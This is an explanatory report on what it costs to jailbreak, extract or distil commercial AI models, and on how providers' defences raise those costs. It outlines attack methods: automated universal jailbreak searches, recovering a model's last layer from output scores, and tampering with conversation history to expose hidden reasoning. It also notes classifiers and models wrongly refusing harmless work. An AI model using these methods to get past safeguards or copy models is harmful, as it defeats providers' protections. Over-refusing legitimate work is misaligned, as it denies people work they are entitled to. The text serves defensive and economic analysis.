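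The two methods can give very different prices. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, puts the cost of breaking Grok in the cyber domain at $24, while the formula gives $206. Grok was still the cheapest model to break, and Gemini the next cheapest, when the researchers varied the formula's settings.

### What "more than $14,200" means

When no variant works, c/p involves a division by zero. Timm and colleagues instead use the rule of three, calculating the cost as if there had been about three successes, which gives a lower bound. If a universal jailbreak of this kind exists for Fable 5, they are 95 percent confident that an attacker who searches in this way would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. The real cost could be far higher, or there might be nothing to find. A larger test that also found nothing would give a larger bound,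 even if the model were the same. FAR.AI uses the same $14,200 wherever it found nothing, so we can't tell from it whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

There is some reason to doubt the bound for biology on Grok and Gemini. Automated judges scored the answers, and when the researchers compared a sample of their verdicts with human ones, the judges had missed 24 percent of the real jailbreaks overall and 33 percent in biology. If they missed a third of the successes of every variant, a biology jailbreak that worked every time would score 67 percent and fail the 75 percent test. The misses can't be quite that even, because ten expert-chosen variants did pass in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the biology result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. (The announcement errs in the other direction when it says that $58 was enough to break Grok in every domain.)

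Missed jailbreaks seem less of a worry for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. People checked 100 answers from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no real jailbreaks.

All of FAR.AI's figures are for an attacker who already has its software. They exclude the cost of building it, which could easily exceed $58 or $278 for a newcomer. The announcement says that the figures measure how hard an attack is to find and are not market prices.

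The $14,200 figure also doesn't apply to other ways of searching. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported universal jailbreaks of two hardened systems. The search took about 660,000 queries and $330 for Anthropic's system, and about 800,000 queries and $210 for OpenAI's. It followed months of research and used accounts exempt from bans. An outsider would also have to pay researchers and buy replacement accounts, which would probably cost much more than the queries.

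### What a jailbreak is worth

Whether these prices are high or low depends on what the finder can do with the jailbreak. Suppose the search costs F and the jailbreak yields n answers before it stops working. If each query costs c and succeeds with probability q, the cost per answer is

**F / n + c / q**

If the search costs $278, the average for Gemini, and each query costs 2 cents and succeeds three times in four, then over 1,000 answers the search adds 28 cents to each answer and the queries add less than 3 cents. If the provider blocks the jailbreak after ten answers, each one costs about $28. Fast patching can therefore raise the cost per answer far more than a higher price per token can, at least for people who want many answers. Someone who needs only a few gains little from reuse and may not care whether the jailbreak is blocked afterwards.

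How long jailbreaks last is not well documented. Timm and colleagues expected word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to work less well, because providers patch the ones that circulate widely. The underlying ideas still work when reworded, so after a patch the finder may have to repeat only part of the search. Not every reported jailbreak leads to a patch. Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, writes from experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee to act on a report. Even a new model may not be much harder to jailbreak. Grok 4.5 resisted the biology jailbreaks that had worked on Grok 4.3, but in the other four domains FAR.AI found about as many jailbreaks as before, or more.

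A jailbreak probably keeps working longer if its finder keeps it secret. A finder who sells copies earns more at first, but every buyer sends traffic that the provider might notice. Buyers will pay less for a jailbreak of Fable if Grok, which is cheaper to break, is good enough for them.

Finally, a jailbroken model may give worse answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with harmless questions whose answers are easy to check, mainly in mathematics and biology. They made models refuse such questions, used eight different jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and compared the accuracy of the answers with that of the original model. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy lost:

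**tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy**

The jailbreak tax is the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, measured only on the questions it answers, so refusals don't affect the figure. The tax varied widely, even among jailbreaks that were about equally good at getting past refusals. Some barely reduced accuracy, while the worst reduced it by 92 percent in mathematics. At that rate, a correct answer costs 12.5 times as much as it would without the tax. The loss could be greater in practice, because someone who needs a model's help with a dangerous task may be unable to tell which answers are correct.

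Those tests used two older models, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and jailbreaks appear to reduce accuracy much less on stronger ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them developed by experienced testers against real safeguards, on several Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 percent of its accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7 percent when allowed to think for as long as possible. That loss makes a correct answer about 8 percent more expensive, which would hardly deter anyone. The strongest attack in the study reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by just 2 percent.

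One reason for the difference is that many of these jailbreaks make the question itself harder to read, and stronger models are better at interpreting the altered text. The researchers also tried ten ways of asking for each jailbreak and reported the best. An attacker would also have to spend something to find the best one, though there are only ten to try. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe.

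The performance loss from jailbreaks may persist longer on difficult work. Across all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8 percent on the test that required the most reasoning and by 12.0 percent on the one that relied most on recall. Both tests were multiple-choice, so they are a poor measure of performance on a long project. In a preliminary experiment with an agentic task, where the model acts on its own over many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals scored 40 percent lower on average under some of the same jailbreaks. A loss of that size would make each success about 1.7 times as expensive.

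## What does it cost to copy a model through its answers?

Someone copying a model can keep most of its answers, whereas someone hunting for jailbreaks discards almost all of them. Copying also seldom requires a jailbreak, because most of the useful questions are ones any customer might ask. The copier may want the model's exact parameters, its training text or, as in the big campaigns of 2026, its abilities. Researchers have extracted some parameters and some training text for between a few cents and a few hundred dollars, but the results fell far short of a working copy of a large model.

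### Exact parameters

Ten years ago, Amazon and a smaller company, BigML, sold predictions from simple models that their customers had trained. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, worked out the parameters of several such models from the predictions alone. The easiest kind to copy was logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability p:

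**log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b**

The customer chooses the inputs x and sees p, so each query gives one equation in the n weights and the constant b. After n + 1 well-chosen queries, the customer has as many equations as unknowns and can solve for the weights and b with ordinary algebra. Copying two models on Amazon took 650 and 1,485 queries, which cost about 7 and 15 cents at Amazon's price of $0.10 per thousand predictions. Returning only a category instead of a probability made the attack harder but didn't stop it.

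A large language model has billions of parameters in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to solve for all of them like this. The last layer is an exception. To choose a token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and it computes these scores from a much shorter list of numbers, h, that the earlier layers produce:

**z = W h**

Here z is the list of scores, perhaps 50,000 of them, while h might have only 1,024 numbers. W is a table of parameters with 50,000 rows and 1,024 columns, and every possible z is a weighted sum of those columns. If someone collects complete lists of scores for many different prompts, the first 1,024 lists will each add something new, and every later list will be a combination of the earlier ones. The number of lists that add something new equals the length of h, which is known as the width of the layer.

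The same lists also reveal W, except for one ambiguity. If G is any invertible 1,024 × 1,024 table, replacing W with WG and h with G⁻¹h gives exactly the same scores, so an attacker can't tell from the outputs which version the provider uses.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this idea to recover the last layers of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, whose widths were 1,024 and 2,048, for less than $20 in queries. They also found the width of the much larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. The width helps a rival guess how big a model is, but the last layer is useless without the ones before it.

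The attack used two features of OpenAI's API. Customers could see the probabilities of the most likely tokens and adjust the scores of tokens they chose, and by combining the two an attacker could recover the full list of scores. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. Against an endpoint that returns only text, an attacker would have to estimate each probability from many repeated queries, which costs far more.

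### Training data

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports that about $200 of queries to ChatGPT yielded more than 10,000 passages that the model had memorised word for word, or about 2 cents a passage. The paper estimates that a larger budget would yield around a gigabyte of this text.

A gigabyte is a tiny fraction of a large model's training data, and a copier could download most of it from the same websites. The passages matter more to people whose private details are in them and publishers who want proof that a company trained on their books. The researchers gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing. They also warned that blocking one prompt leaves the memorised text in the model.

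### How distillation works

A distiller doesn't try to find out what is inside a model, but trains another one, often open-weight, to give similar answers. The first model is the teacher and the second the student. For a question x and a teacher's answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces the quantity

**loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)**

where P is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The loss is zero if the student would have written the teacher's answer with certainty. The student ends up with entirely different parameters, and it learns mostly what the questions covered.

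The teacher can also write practice problems for the student or grade the student's own attempts. The student then learns from the grades through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. A grade is only a few tokens long, so it costs much less than a worked solution.

For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford bought 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $500 and trained a small open model on them for less than $100. The small model seemed to behave much like OpenAI's. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested models trained this way more carefully in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. On tests of knowledge and skill, they closed little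 or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered well.

Students now start from much better models, and a few good examples can improve them more. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by a Google model. The student beat OpenAI's o1-preview, a leading reasoning model a few months earlier, on competition mathematics. However, the researchers had collected 59,000 questions and selected the 1,000 from those. The student probably also had most of the necessary knowledge already and learned from the examples to think for longer. If so, the same examples would do little for a weaker student.

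### What the February campaigns may have cost

A distiller pays for tokens, accounts and labour like any other large sender, and also pays to train the student model. The campaign makes sense if the total cost is less than what it would cost to get the same ability some other way.

Of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, mostly about coding and using software tools. Moonshot accounted for over 3.4 million, on similar subjects and on operating a computer from its screen. DeepSeek accounted for 150,000. Anthropic didn't publish token counts or say which Claude models answered, so any estimate in dollars depends on assumptions about both.

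In the table, an exchange is one query and one answer, and all exchanges are assumed to have been used to train a model. The costs are based on the list price of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model at the time, which was $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, without discounts for bulk work or repeated input. The three cases differ only in length. A short exchange has 1,000 input and 500 output tokens, a medium one has 4,000 and 2,000, and a long one has 20,000 and 4,000. Long exchanges are common when a model works through a large codebase.

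| Company | Exchanges | Short | Medium | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | $1,600 | $6,300 | $18,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | $36,000 | $143,000 | $408,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | $137,000 | $546,000 | $1.56 million |
| **Total** | **16.55 million** | **$174,000** | **$695,000** | **$1.99 million** |

If every query had gone to Claude Opus 4.5, at $5 and $25, the total would be between $290,000 and $3.3 million. If the companies bought resold access at a tenth of the list price, it would be between $17,000 and $200,000. At $1 each, 24,000 accounts would add $24,000, though a reseller's price would already include them. Ten engineers on the campaigns for three months at $50 an hour would cost $260,000, so in the short case labour could easily cost more than the tokens. The table leaves out the cost of training the students, which a company would have to pay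 whatever data it used.

Two later statements suggest different lengths for an exchange. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), an American security advisory, describes billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, which suggests something like the short case. But *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's defences, reports the company as saying that it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. Trillions would be hard to reach with short exchanges, even in the largest campaign yet disclosed.

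Anthropic attributed that campaign to Alibaba and counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. On the table's assumptions, they would cost between $1.6 million and $18 million. Traffic peaked at almost 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account, compared with 26 per account per day in Anthropic's earlier accusation against Alibaba. That earlier campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, so the two counts may overlap.

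Small campaigns cost very little. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* describes one that sent Google's Gemini over 100,000 requests. That many medium-length exchanges would cost about $4,200 at the Claude price.

### What the copier saves

The saving is harder to estimate than the bill. A company that couldn't use Claude would probably take answers from an open-weight model, or set its own model problems that a computer can check and reward it for the right answers. The saving is what it would have cost to make up the difference in quality between those methods and Claude's answers. The price of handwritten solutions is a poor measure of the saving, because nobody would commission 13 million of them. If a programmer earning $50 an hour needed an hour to write and check each worked solution, they would cost $650 million, more than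 a thousand times the medium estimate for MiniMax.

This difference shrinks as free models improve, which may explain why MiniMax, in the middle of its campaign, moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Copiers also seem willing to target the most expensive models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers seven kinds of misuse, from cyberattacks to weapons development, and the only case that involved the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, was distillation.

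For comparison, DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.6 million, which covered the computing for the final training run but not the earlier research and experiments. The NSA, CISA and FBI call this figure misleading because it also omits the true cost of data that DeepSeek took from American models. That data may have been valuable, but adding the price of the queries would hardly change the figure. Even if all 150,000 exchanges were long, they would have cost $18,000, about 0.3 percent of $5.6 million. However, DeepSeek may have sent many more queries to other companies, or to Anthropic without being noticed.

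### Why reasoning is worth more than answers

A modern model writes out its reasoning before it answers a hard question, often at much greater length than the answer. The reasoning contains attempts, checks and corrections, which give a student model far more to imitate than finished code does. Most leading providers now show customers only a summary of this reasoning.

Anthropic compared two student models in October 2026, 许 reports. One learned from the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and the other from summaries of that reasoning. Both were tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source software that a model has to fix. The student that learned from full reasoning scored 80.4 percent and the other 71.8 percent, a difference of 43 problems. That difference is probably too large to be explained by chance in which problems were chosen.

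How well summaries protect a model depends on how good the student was at the start, which 许's account leaves out. If the student started at 70 percent, it would have gained 10.4 points from the full reasoning and only 1.8 from the summaries, so hiding the reasoning would have prevented most of the gain. If it started at 40 percent, the summaries would have given it nearly four fifths of the gain from the full reasoning, and the copier would have little reason to give up.

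OpenAI reported a similar result in November for coding and defensive security work. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that student models trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries, even after some further reinforcement learning. O'Shei, a software blogger, objects to hiding the reasoning because customers pay for those tokens and need to read them to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

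Copiers pay for reasoning tokens even when the provider doesn't show them. Suppose a model writes 4,500 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, and the provider shortens the reasoning to 450 tokens. The copier pays for 5,000 tokens and gets 950, so each token of training text costs about five times as much as it would if the provider showed the full reasoning.

Some of the best public evidence for the value of reasoning comes from one of the accused companies. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained smaller open models on 800,000 examples, most of them with full reasoning from its own R1. A 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition for American school pupils. The same base model scored 47.0 percent after extensive reinforcement learning without a teacher. Other comparisons give different results, and *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must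 Consider the Reasoning Boundary* argues that this conflict makes it unclear where the value of a frontier model's reasoning comes from.

### The campaign against OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity to early July. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, there were 15,000 suspicious users.

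The campaign used very few prompts, averaging four per user over the two days. Even if each prompt produced 10,000 tokens at $40 per million, the current price of Fable 5.2's output, the tokens would have cost $6,400. At $1 each, 15,000 accounts would have cost more than twice as much. The answers could still have been useful, since Muennighoff and colleagues needed only a thousand examples with reasoning. OpenAI has not said how many of the prompts succeeded.

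OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot and says it can't tell whether the rest was related. It published no evidence for the attribution and told Johnson that it was withholding further details for security reasons. It also said that other companies' models had the same weakness and that it had shared information with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

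### How much does copying explain?

The NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest claim. They describe distillation as the core of model development at six Chinese companies (the four already mentioned, plus StepFun and Z.AI) and say the Chinese government probably knows about it.

Parts of the agencies' case are careless. They list the American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period, in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Later updates to both might account for some of the other models on the list. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away under a licence that lets people build on it. These mistakes are a reason not to rely on the advisory for what went into a particular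 model, though they don't show that the campaigns never happened.

China's Ministry of Commerce said on 9 September that the accusations had no basis in fact or law and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. It told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, though the web pages used for its base model contained some text generated by those models.

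The ministry is right about the technique. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and says leading companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. DeepSeek lets anyone distil R1. American providers object to distillation without permission, since they forbid customers to train competing models on their output. The Decoder was somewhat sarcastic about the American complaints of data theft, presumably because the companies had trained on other people's writing without asking.

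There are also technical reasons to doubt that copying explains most of the progress. A model trained on another model's answers needs to start from a strong base model, as Gudibande and colleagues found, and a chatbot's answers are a poor substitute for the trillions of tokens used to train one. Chinese companies can also train models to reason without using a foreign model's answers. In one DeepSeek experiment, reinforcement learning without any worked examples raised a model's score on the same mathematics competition from 15.6 percent to over 70 percent.

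The size of the campaigns supports the doubters in DeepSeek's case but not in MiniMax's. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of medium length, they contained about 0.9 billion tokens, against the 14.8 trillion it used to train the base of V3. That comparison is a little unfair because the later stages of training use far fewer examples and affect behaviour more. But DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are also less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it made for its own small models, and some of those exchanges were grades or attempts to reword politically sensitive questions for Chinese censors. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are sixteen times those 800,000 examples, enough to supply a large part of a model's later training. Some of that traffic may have been ordinary work, since the agencies say that MiniMax's programmers also used Claude to write and check the company's software.

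Nearly all the figures come from companies that compete with the accused. Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips, because it says Chinese progress looks more independent than it is. It probably counted the exchanges correctly, since it has the logs. It also gives some reasons for naming each company, such as request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But its logs can't show how much the answers improved a rival's model. Only the accused companies could measure that, by training the same model with and without those answers.

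The next year may provide a rough test of how much these companies depend on copying. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that new restrictions have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. If copying is central to the companies' work, their next models should fall further behind. If they keep pace, either copying mattered less than the agencies believe or the companies have found another model to copy.

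## Can rate limits, identity checks and fees price attackers out?

A provider can make attacks more expensive without knowing which customers are attackers. It can slow down every account, make accounts harder to get, or charge for queries that used to be free. These measures also inconvenience honest customers or raise their bills, and resellers weaken most of them.

### How a rate limit works

Anthropic limits its API with a method called a token bucket, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*. (The tokens in the name are permits, not pieces of text.) Each account has a bucket of permits that refills at a steady rate. A query uses up one permit, and the API rejects queries while the bucket is empty. If the bucket holds B permits and gains r per minute, the account can send at most

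**B + r × t**

queries in t minutes. The size of the bucket limits sudden bursts, but over a long campaign only the refill rate matters.

Anthropic sets separate limits for queries, input tokens and output tokens, and a sender who reaches any of them has to wait. The limits apply to a whole organisation, so creating more API keys doesn't raise them. The table gives the limits for Anthropic's Fable 5 models and OpenAI's Astra, Sol and Terra models. The OpenAI figures come from its *Rate limits*.

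| Tier | Monthly spending cap | Queries per minute | Tokens per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Start | $500 | 4,000 | 500,000 input, 100,000 output |
| Anthropic, Build | $1,000 | 10,000 | 1.5 million input, 300,000 output |
| Anthropic, Scale | $200,000 | 13,000 | 4 million input, 800,000 output |
| OpenAI, Build | $500 | 5,000 | 1 million |
| OpenAI, Launch | $5,000 | 10,000 | 4 million |
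| OpenAI, Grow | $200,000 | 15,000 | 40 million |

Anthropic assigns organisations to one of three tiers based on their usage history and standing, though new customers may start below all three. OpenAI's customers reach its tiers by buying a total of $5, $100 or $500 in credits. These purchases are prepayments rather than fees, so a sender who uses all the credits pays nothing extra to reach a tier.

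### From a limit to a price

If a sender spreads N queries evenly over A accounts, and each account sends r queries per minute or per day, the campaign takes

**N / (A × r)**

minutes or days. With questions of 200 tokens and answers of 300, a Fable account on the Start tier runs out of output tokens first, after 333 queries a minute. The next table shows how long a million such queries would take at that speed and at two slower ones, which come from the campaigns that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. Accounts averaged about 860 queries each on the busiest day of one campaign and 26 a day over the whole of the other.

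| Accounts | 333 queries a minute | 860 queries a day | 26 queries a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 hours | 3.2 years | 105 years |
| 100 | 30 minutes | 12 days | 13 months |
| 10,000 | 18 seconds | 3 hours | 4 days |

A single Start account would need more than two years to send a million queries, because its monthly cap of $500 covers only about 37,000 of them. Split across 100 accounts, the queries would cost $136 per account, so the cap would have no effect. On the cheaper Haiku 5.5, a single Start account could send the full million in half a day for $170.

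The published limits therefore do little to stop a campaign of this size. Accounts in real campaigns seem to send far fewer queries than the limits allow, presumably because heavy use attracts attention. At 26 queries a day, a sender who wants to finish within 30 days needs about 1,280 accounts. If an account costs a dollars and lasts T days before the campaign ends or the provider bans it, accounts add

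**a / (r × T)**

dollars to the cost of each query. At 26 queries a day for 30 days, a $1 account adds 0.13 cents. A $30 account adds 3.8 cents, nearly three times what Anthropic charges for the query itself on Fable 5.2. The price of an account looks like a fixed cost, but a campaign twice as large needs twice as many accounts, so it works as a marginal cost and can deter large campaigns too.

A provider could get the same effect by lowering r, but this would hurt honest customers first. A programmer whose coding agent sends hundreds of queries an hour couldn't use an account limited to 26 a day. Lower limits for new accounts are a compromise. They inconvenience a genuine newcomer for a while, but they apply again each time a banned sender opens a new account.

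Some campaigns spread their prompts across so many accounts that no tolerable rate limit would affect them. In the July campaign against OpenAI, the suspicious users sent an average of four prompts each over two days. Only the price of accounts could have made that campaign more expensive. At $1 each, accounts would have added an average of 25 cents to the cost of each prompt.

Resellers share accounts among customers, so a distiller pays for only part of each one. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillers' queries with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

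### Raising the price of an account

Many online services ask new customers for a phone number or a bank card. The check takes an honest customer a minute or two, but it shuts out people whose country or bank the provider doesn't support. Passing it doesn't seem to cost a professional attacker much, since resellers can sell the free credit from new Anthropic accounts for less than a dollar.

An identity check should cost an attacker more, because each account needs a different person. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government ID and a live selfie in April 2026. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the process typically takes less than five minutes. At $50 an hour, five minutes of an honest customer's time is worth about $4, though privacy may matter more to many people. Persona,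 the outside company that runs the checks, collects a template of the customer's face. Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm who people are.

OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, according to its *API Organization Verification*, and may block people who try to verify several. It rejects expired documents, scans and digital IDs, and its staff can't override the result, which can shut out honest customers who have the wrong documents. OpenAI asks for verification only for certain products and models, and customers who fail can keep using whatever they already had. The check therefore makes only the restricted models harder to probe.

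Both companies also verify businesses. OpenAI may ask for a legal name, an address, a tax or registration number, official documents and proof that the applicant can act for the business. Setting up a shell company presumably costs more than paying somebody to verify their identity with a passport, but the shell company may get a much larger allowance.

Identity checks are much weaker when one verified account can send a lot of traffic. On Anthropic's Scale tier, a single account could send the million questions to a Fable model in a little over six hours, well within its spending cap. If each account cost $30 to get, the identity check would add $30 to the cost of the campaign, compared with $30,000 if the sender needed 1,000 accounts. Verification and volume limits therefore work best together, with large allowances only for customers the provider knows well.

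A thief with a stolen key avoids identity checks, because the key's owner has already passed them. Since 5 November, Anthropic has let organisations list the internet addresses from which it should accept their queries, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. This makes a leaked key less useful from other addresses, but the owner has to keep the list up to date.

Legitimate businesses also resell access, and banning one of them cuts off all its customers. The same release notes describe a partial remedy from October. A reseller can tell Anthropic which end customer sent each query, so that Anthropic can restrict or ban only that customer. A reseller who depends on fraudulent accounts has no reason to cooperate.

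Under vetted access, providers apply the strictest checks to the most sensitive abilities. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, only to organisations that have passed one of its verification programmes, such as the one for cybersecurity. Both models cost the same per token, so the main added burden for an approved customer is paperwork and delay. Unaffiliated security researchers may be unable to get access. For an attacker, the cheapest way to reach a vetted model may be to steal or rent an approved customer's access. This makes an approved customer's key worth far more than an ordinary one, but a provider can monitor a short list of approved customers much more closely than it can monitor everyone else.

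### Charging computing time

Instead of charging a fee, some services require proof of work, a puzzle that the sender's machine must solve before it gets an answer. In a common version, the machine guesses numbers until a standard calculation gives a result that begins with d zeros in binary. This takes 2^d guesses on average, so each extra zero doubles the work, but the provider can check the solution with one calculation.

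A puzzle of fixed difficulty burdens everyone equally. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposed adjusting the difficulty to how much a user's queries reveal. The provider estimates this with differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting how much an answer can reveal about the data behind it, and sets harder puzzles as each user's running total grows. The paper reports that the answers stayed the same and that the work required of honest users less than doubled, while the work required of many attackers rose much more.

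The paper came out before ChatGPT, and its method probably works less well against today's distillers. They ask many of the same questions as ordinary programmers, so their queries may not look unusually revealing. They also spread those queries over thousands of accounts, which keeps each account's total low. To combine the totals, the provider would have to recognise which accounts belong to the same pool.

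The puzzles would also have to be very slow to add much to an attacker's costs. Suppose an hour on a rented processor core costs 5 cents. To double the cost of the example query, the puzzle would have to take 12 seconds for a query to Haiku 5.5 and 16 minutes for one to Fable 5.2. An honest person on an old phone would wait longer than an attacker with a rack of servers, and a thief could solve the puzzles on somebody else's machines. A provider that already bills its customers can get the same result by raising the price. Proof of work makes more sense on a free chat page, where users aren't billed.

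If an endpoint required proof of work, anyone reselling access would have to solve the puzzles and pass on the cost. Proof of work might be harder than a fee to avoid through payment fraud, because a dishonest reseller can reverse a card payment but can't undo computing it has already done.

### Charging for blocked queries

If a provider doesn't charge for blocked queries, a jailbreak hunter can test attacks against its classifier for free. Each blocked query uses some of the provider's computing power and helps the hunter choose the next attempt. On Anthropic's API, the reply includes the policy area that caused the block.

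On 24 September 2026, Anthropic resumed charging for queries that its classifiers block before any output, in the three categories with few false positives. At Fable 5.2's price, a blocked query of 200 tokens now costs 0.16 cents, or $1,600 per million queries. For an attacker whose own model writes the queries for $150 per million, this raises the total cost of a million blocked attempts to $1,750, nearly twelve times as much as before.

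The fee is still small in absolute terms. If Anthropic had blocked and billed all 660,000 queries in the UK AI Security Institute's $330 search for a universal jailbreak, the search would have cost about $1,060 more. That is a large increase, but probably much less than an outsider would spend on labour and accounts. If an attacker used a stolen key, the key's owner would pay the fee.

Honest customers pay the fee when a classifier wrongly blocks their queries. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, reports that Anthropic puts the false positive rate of its safeguards for Claude's reasoning below 0.1 percent. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a customer who sent a million harmless queries of 200 tokens each would have 1,000 of them blocked and pay $1.60 in fees. Most customers would lose more from the missing answers than from the fee. But if fewer than one query in a thousand is malicious,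 honest customers would pay for most of the blocks.

Some wrongly blocked queries cost much more than the average. When an agent works on a long task, each query can include everything it has read so far. A wrongly blocked query with 500,000 input tokens costs $4 on Fable 5.2 at the full input price, and the developer pays again if another model answers it. Mistakes also affect some users more than others. A biology laboratory, for example, will trigger the biology classifier much more often than a furniture shop. Anthropic says its classifiers can block harmless work in cybersecurity, the life sciences and machine learning.

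Google may be charging for refusals less deliberately. In *Issue: Gemini 3.1 Pro charges tokens for safety-rejected requests*, a post on the company's developer forum, a user complains that Gemini 3 Pro blocked unsafe queries without charge, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons about them and writes a refusal, and Google charges for both. If so, attackers pay more for each refused attempt than they would if a classifier blocked it, but honest customers also pay more when the model refuses their requests by mistake.

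Providers can also hide the block. Anthropic first released Fable 5 with some invisible safeguards, then made them visible in June after deciding that hiding them was the wrong choice. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," the company said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). It said invisible ones could be narrower, with very few false positives. An attacker who can't see a block has to pay a judge to work out what happened, but honest customers can't see it either, so they can't appeal or rephrase.

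### Anthropic's measures against distillation

The defences that Anthropic described in October 2026 mainly protect the model's reasoning, the most valuable part of its output to distillers trying to copy it. In a long conversation, the API returns Claude's reasoning from each turn as an encrypted block, and the developer's program sends the blocks back with the next message so that Claude can build on its earlier work. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, distillers had been altering earlier parts of conversations to make Claude reveal what was in the blocks.

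The API now checks that a reasoning block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If they have changed, the query fails unless the developer has set the API to remove the affected reasoning and continue. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the check applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation there. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, the check applies to every account. The exemption probably makes older accounts more valuable to distillers, at least while the older models are worth copying.

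Some honest developers have to rewrite their software. Programs may fail the check if they shorten a long conversation to save money, insert reminders or change the available tools halfway through. Removing the reasoning keeps such a program running, but Claude may then have to redo it, which can significantly increase output tokens. Anthropic offers replacements for the common kinds of editing and points out that unedited conversations are cheaper and faster because the API can reuse text it has already processed. People who use Claude through its chat page or Anthropic's own coding tool don't have to do anything.

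On several recent models, only the account that produced a block of reasoning, or one linked to it, can use that block, so a distiller can't simply move half-finished work to a new account after a ban. According to the developer guide, also called *Preserved thinking*, the API can also ignore reasoning produced by another account that is no longer in good standing. Both rules make losing an account more damaging, because the sender loses the work as well as the login.

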